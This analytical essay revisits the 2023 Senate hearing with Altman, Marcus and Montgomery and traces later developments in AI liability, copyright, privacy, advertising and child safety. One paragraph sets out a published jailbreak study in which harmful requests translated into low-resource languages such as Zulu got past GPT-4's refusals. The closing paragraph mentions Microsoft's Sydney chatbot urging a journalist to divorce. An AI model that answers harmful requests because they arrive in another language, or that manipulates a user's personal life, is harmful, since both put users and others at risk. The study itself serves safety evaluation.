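Richard Durbin said that Congress, through Section 230, had given online platforms "breathing space" when the industry was new. He was unhappy with the results, which included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. "Me, either," said Altman. Durbin reminded him that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 did not cover generative AI, and asked what Congress should learn from that law. Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer, but he thought a new technology needed a new framework, with responsibility divided among companies like his, those who build products on their models, and users.

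Lindsey Graham asked about existing law. He described a mother who reports three times that an app is being used to bully her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. All three witnesses agreed that people harmed by AI should have a remedy. Marcus distinguished between "reproducing content and generating content", and much of the legal argument depends on that distinction. A social network mostly passes on its users' words, which Section 230 covers, but a chatbot composes its own, so its maker would have a much harder time claiming the same protection.

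Graham asked Altman, "If I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said that this was beyond his legal expertise. Asked whether OpenAI had ever been sued, he said that it had, mostly over "pretty frivolous things". When Graham asked again whether people could sue the company behind such a tool, Altman said "Yes", but then spoke of what ought to happen, saying that companies should have clear responsibility. He also confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. He answered more clearly when Hawley raised the subject in the second round, asking "Can't people sue us?" and saying he thought that many existing laws would allow it.

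Hawley proposed lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, which he expected the industry to capture. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Congress would create a federal private right of action, so that anyone harmed by medical or election misinformation from an AI system could bring evidence to court, alone or with others in a class action. The press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), features this part of the exchange.

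Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers rich and would be too slow, because litigation can take a decade or more. "You think it'd be slower than Congress?" Hawley asked. Marcus said that in some ways it would. Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. His reply answers the complaint about slowness well, because a company that fears a huge verdict may change its product long before any trial.

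A right to sue doesn't answer Marcus's other objection, that the law had gaps. He gave the example of someone producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Courts are used to one false statement that injures one person. If a flood of false stories makes a whole electorate worse informed, it is hard to say who the plaintiff is, what that person lost, or which story caused the loss. Hawley's example of election misinformation has this problem, and a right to sue would not solve it unless Congress also defined the injury. Marcus also said nobody really knew whether Section 230 applied. Hawley thought Congress could easily settle that by declaring that it didn't, and Marcus called this "an important start".

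### What the witnesses wrote about liability

Montgomery had told Graham that IBM wanted liability to depend on a standard of reasonable care. At the end of Hawley's questions, Blumenthal said that such a duty of care "fits the idea of a private right of action", and Montgomery replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." She added that AI is not a shield, and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or a tool made the decision.

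Montgomery's written answers of 5 June 2023, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), took the opposite position. IBM asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". It also saw no need for a new liability framework, because judges could mostly work through the questions using common law, the rules courts have built up through past decisions. But it agreed that Section 230 should not protect AI.

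These positions can be partly reconciled. The common law of negligence already requires reasonable care, so IBM could accept that duty while opposing a new statute that gave more people the right to sue over it. But Blumenthal had explicitly mentioned the private right of action, and Montgomery said yes to it without qualification. The written answer is the better guide to IBM's position because the company had time to consider it. That answer leaves enforcement to the agencies that Montgomery had conceded to Coons were weak.

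Marcus agreed with Altman that a new framework was needed. He wanted companies to be held responsible for harm they cause indirectly, for example when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. He also wanted generative systems licensed and watermarked so that investigators could trace the harm to its source.

Altman wrote that AI services, the companies building on them and users should each be responsible for "the choices that they each control". A court would ask whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or worked around them. He warned that overly strict liability would lead companies to censor their models, while overly lax liability would let them profit at society's expense.

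The principle is fair, but in practice it helps OpenAI, which writes the usage rules. The more OpenAI forbids on paper, the more often it can say that an injured user broke the rules. New York's RAISE Act similarly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. It also states that it creates no private right of action. Illinois creates none either, and in California only the attorney general can seek fines for breaking the frontier-model rules.

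### The bills and the lawsuits

On 14 June 2023, less than a month after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill expired with that Congress. In September 2025 Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which is closer to what Hawley had described at the hearing. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. That December, Durbin and Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 entirely after two years. As of September 2026, the federal right to sue that Hawley wanted was still a proposal.

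The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would instead protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such a developer would be protected even if it had been careless. Durbin regretted this kind of early protection for a new industry.

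The answer to Graham's question was yes, because people have sued OpenAI under laws that existed before the hearing. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued in June 2023, three weeks after Graham asked, because a journalist had received a false claim from ChatGPT that Walters was accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025. The judge found, among other things, that ChatGPT's warnings about its mistakes would have stopped a reasonable reader from taking the claim as fact, and that the journalist hadn't believed it.

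Claims of physical harm are a more serious test. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence and for selling a defective product. OpenAI replied that November, denying responsibility and arguing that the boy had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. This closely matched the division of responsibility Altman had recommended to Durbin in 2023.

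By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued it in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry, and the states' allegations have not been proved. The attorneys general were able to sue without Graham's agency or Hawley's statute.

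## What AI companies owe creators, users, children and competitors

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee raised the complaint of her state's songwriters. The weekend before the hearing, she had asked for a song that sounded like country singer Garth Brooks and got a different version of "Simple Man". She had also found imitations of Brooks made with Jukebox, OpenAI's 2020 music generator, and inferred that OpenAI had trained it on his songs. She asked Altman who would own such a song and how the artist would get paid. She then asked him to commit to not training on copyrighted songs, or using artists' voices and likenesses, without the artists' consent.

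Altman had already said that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". But when Blackburn asked for the commitment, which also covered ChatGPT and other models, he never said yes or no. He replied that Jukebox was a research release that hardly anyone used, and promised only that artists should benefit, "no matter what the law is".

He also didn't say who would own the song. The US Copyright Office gave a partial answer in January 2025, when it concluded that copyright protects human authorship and that writing a prompt is not enough by itself to count as authorship. Someone who asks an AI for a Garth Brooks song and changes nothing probably owns no copyright in the result.

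Blackburn suggested paying creators through something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties from internet and satellite radio for performers and record labels. Altman had not heard of it, and she told him to "get back to me on that." The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record lists no written questions from Blackburn and no reply to her, though Altman may have answered her office privately. Neither of them mentioned that an internet radio station that pays the legal rate doesn't need the performer's permission. A similar system for AI could get songwriters paid, but it might take away the consent Blackburn was also asking for.

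### Learning from a work

Thom Tillis asked in writing what records OpenAI kept of the copyrighted works in its training data. Altman answered that the company kept records of its development work, and for Jukebox he referred Tillis to a published paper. That paper describes 1.2 million songs that OpenAI's researchers had collected by crawling the web, so Blackburn's guess about Brooks was reasonable.

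Tillis also asked whether creators would get control over the use of their work. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted" as a matter of public policy, though it understood creators' fears. He was willing to let creators opt out. An opt-out gives them much less control than he had endorsed in front of Blackburn, because a company may use any work until its creator objects.

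Altman's example was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of ChatGPT's training data, which leaves out sites if their owners ask. But a songwriter whose lyrics appear on somebody else's site cannot make that request. Tillis had also asked about works already used to train existing models, and Altman's answer did not address them.

Altman defended his position in his reply to Blumenthal, writing that a model learns statistical patterns, such as grammar and sentence structure. He compared it to a person who learns a foreign language by immersion and then says new things in it. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a similar comparison, in cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. William Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing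 books. Vince Chhabria replied two days later that teaching schoolchildren doesn't give one person the means to generate countless competing works. Both companies won on the question of training itself, Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of lost sales.

Chhabria's objection fits Blackburn's songwriters better, because they lose work if listeners can get a passable imitation for free, even if the model copies no line of the original. OpenAI did pay for some material, and Altman cited its licence with Shutterstock, the stock image company. But he described such licences as payment for "specialized content", so they would not help a songwriter whose lyrics were already on the open web.

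Blackburn later worked on giving people control over their voices and likenesses, the part of her request that Altman had accepted most readily. She, Coons, Klobuchar and Tillis introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would let people take action against anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorised digital replica of them.

### Local news

Amy Klobuchar thought newspapers faced the same problem. She and Kennedy had a bill to let news organisations bargain jointly with companies such as Google and Facebook over payment. She cited a Northwestern University forecast that a third of the newspapers that existed two decades earlier would be gone by 2025. She said local newspapers needed to be "compensated for their content and not have it stolen".

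Altman said that GPT-4 was a poor way to find recent news because its training data ended in 2021, and that he would like to help local papers if he could. That was a weak defence, since a model can learn from a newspaper's archive without knowing recent news. It also stopped applying to ChatGPT in October 2024, when OpenAI added web search. Marcus warned that websites written by bots would also compete with local papers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had already found about 50 of them, and he expected many more.

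Two months after the hearing, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds local news, to help newsrooms experiment with AI. OpenAI's payments for content went mainly to large publishers, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. Klobuchar had worried about papers too small to negotiate alone or to "go out and sue all the time". The Judiciary Committee approved her bill in June 2023, but it expired when that Congress ended.

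### Whose data the opt-out covers

Altman didn't correct Blackburn when she praised him for deciding that OpenAI's models would not train on consumer data, though the policy was narrower than that. He described it accurately in the second round, when Blumenthal asked about privacy. OpenAI did not train on data that business customers sent through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and kept that data for 30 days to check for misuse. ChatGPT users could opt out of training and delete their history, but otherwise OpenAI could train on their conversations.

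Jon Ossoff turned to privacy right after asking about police who might seek a warrant based on a model's prediction. Altman agreed that the United States should have a national privacy law. He said people should at least be able to opt out of companies using their data and to delete it easily. Ossoff asked how this would work for information about people that companies scrape from the open web.

Altman clarified that his earlier remark was about what people type into ChatGPT, including their questions. He thought people should have more ways to remove their data from the public web, but said a model that could browse would still find and link to whatever remained.

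The right that Altman favoured would therefore protect only OpenAI's users. Someone who has never used ChatGPT has no setting to change, even if a model was trained on an old news story or forum post about them. Montgomery told Blumenthal that IBM filters personal information out of the public data it uses to train language models. That could also protect people who don't use its products, though she did not say how much of that information the filter removes.

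In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue a company that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent. The bill covers both the gap Ossoff pointed out and Blackburn's complaint.

### Languages other than English

Alex Padilla was worried about users who prefer a language other than English. He said that most research on making language models fair had used English, and that social media companies had spent too little on moderating content in other languages. Montgomery talked about IBM's tools for detecting bias until he asked her again about language, and then said that the models IBM used for its clients were available in many languages. Altman was more specific, citing OpenAI's work with the government of Iceland to include Icelandic in GPT-4. He said GPT-4 also did well in many other languages, even far down a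 list "ranked by number of speakers".

OpenAI's own results suggest that he chose the wrong ranking. Its technical report on GPT-4, published two months before the hearing, shows that the model answered 85.5% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly in English, 76.5% in Icelandic and 62% in Telugu. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, while Telugu, a language of southern India, has more than 80 million. The amount of online text and developers' effort probably matter more than the number of speakers, although OpenAI translated the questions by machine, and poor translations may explain some of the difference. The gaps were smaller by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored about ten points lower in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, than in Spanish on a human-translated version of the test.

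The evidence on safety was worse. In October 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University gave GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English and in translation. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, but 53% did in Zulu. An attacker who tried several little-used languages in turn succeeded with 79%. Newer models may do better, but Altman had been praising GPT-4, and the result was very close to the failure Padilla had warned about.

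### Advertising and the nonprofit

Cory Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and capped its investors' returns. When Booker asked why it had done so, Altman said the founders had wanted to build the technology "with humanity's best interests at heart". Marcus had warned in his opening statement that missions drift, and had quoted OpenAI's original aim of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

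Booker then asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements. "I wouldn't say never," Altman said. He said that advertising might be the only way for OpenAI to serve some people, but that he really liked having subscriptions.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit, and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and took about a quarter of the shares. Three months later OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of advertisements for American adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called this "a major shift for the company".

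OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By 31 August its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which described advertising as "one pillar" of the company's business model. In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

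Altman's answer to Booker has held up well. He left open the possibility of ads, and his reason was close to the one OpenAI gave in 2026, wider access for people who don't pay much. His written answer to Durbin in June 2023 has not held up well. He wrote, "We do not sell ads, build user profiles, or attempt to maximize" the time people spend with OpenAI's products. The company now sells ads and personalises them unless the user turns that off. It also lets users clear the data it uses for advertising, so it evidently keeps some information about what might interest them. It still says that it does not optimise for time spent, and it promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it never sells users' data to advertisers.

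OpenAI can revise such promises at any time. In January it ruled out ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics. By 12 August it was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### Children

Ossoff asked Altman about children using ChatGPT. Altman said that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but that people got around such rules "all the time". OpenAI therefore tried to make the product safe for everyone, and refused some things it would have allowed if it had known that all users were adults. He had told Hirono that OpenAI refused adult content. In written answers, he added that OpenAI asked users' ages to keep out those under 13, closed accounts it found younger children had made, and checked uploaded images for known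 child abuse material.

Ossoff said companies that depend on screen time had repeatedly designed their products to hold everyone's attention, including children's. He advised Altman to "get way ahead of this issue" because Ossoff and his colleagues would otherwise "look very harshly" on OpenAI. Altman said he couldn't agree more. He said OpenAI tried not to maximise engagement and repeated the two reasons he had given Hawley: it was short of chips and had no advertising.

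Neither reason offered lasting protection. A company can buy more chips, and OpenAI has started selling ads. Even a subscription business wants its customers to come back each month. But OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are minors, so it should earn little advertising money directly from children.

The approach Altman described to Ossoff in 2023 restricted adults in order to protect children OpenAI could not identify. The company has since turned to predicting users' ages. In September 2025, weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and said it was building a system to estimate a user's age and give teenagers a stricter version of ChatGPT. The following month Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, but OpenAI later postponed the plan. The newer approach gives adults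 more freedom, but a child whom the system mistakes for an adult loses the protection.

Ossoff had said senators would be harsh, and on 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, written by Hawley and Blumenthal. The bill would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or be violent. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human, which Montgomery and Altman had both asked for in 2023.

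In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from his office, Senator Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'". Civil liberties and privacy groups thought the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Their worry is understandable, because a lonely teenager can use a general chatbot for company even if no one sold it as a companion.

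In August another Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal had mentioned in his opening statement in 2023. The House had already passed its own version, so the two chambers would have to settle their differences (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The article also reports that the Senate committee voted on four proposals, covering addictive design and AI chatbots.

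### Few builders, many customers

Booker said it was "terrifying" how few companies already controlled so much of people's lives, and that AI was going the same way. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Google was backing Anthropic while building its own models. Altman said only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw a benefit in the public having fewer developers to watch, as long as there were enough to give consumers a choice. Marcus feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a handful of firms would shape people's beliefs through data that nobody outside could inspect.

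When Booker returned to the subject in the second round, Altman said that few companies would build models, but anyone could use OpenAI's API. He described a "Cambrian explosion" of new businesses that were doing so cheaply, and said this was how AI was already being democratised. Booker had heard similar promises about earlier technologies, and still expected AI to be "very centralized to a few players".

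Altman was right that cheap access spreads the benefits of AI, but OpenAI keeps control. It sets the price of its API and the rules for using it, and can launch a product that competes with its own customers. The railroads that Welch mentioned are a useful comparison, because they disregarded the interests of farmers who depended on them. Having many customers was part of their power. The businesses that now advertise in ChatGPT are in a similar position to those farmers, since they depend on OpenAI to reach its users.

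Customers are safer if they can switch to another provider. Altman praised open-source developers, and OpenAI now expects freely available models to come closer in capability to the most advanced ones. If that happens, a business that dislikes OpenAI's terms will be able to use one of those models instead. But the public will also have many more developers to watch, and the benefit Altman saw in having only a few will be lost.

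Blumenthal said that antitrust law, though more than a century old, was still inadequate, and that new rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger". Marcus told Booker that he had changed the course of his career in February 2023 because of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft kept it on the market. He thought Altman's values had become clear that day, but worried that "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them".
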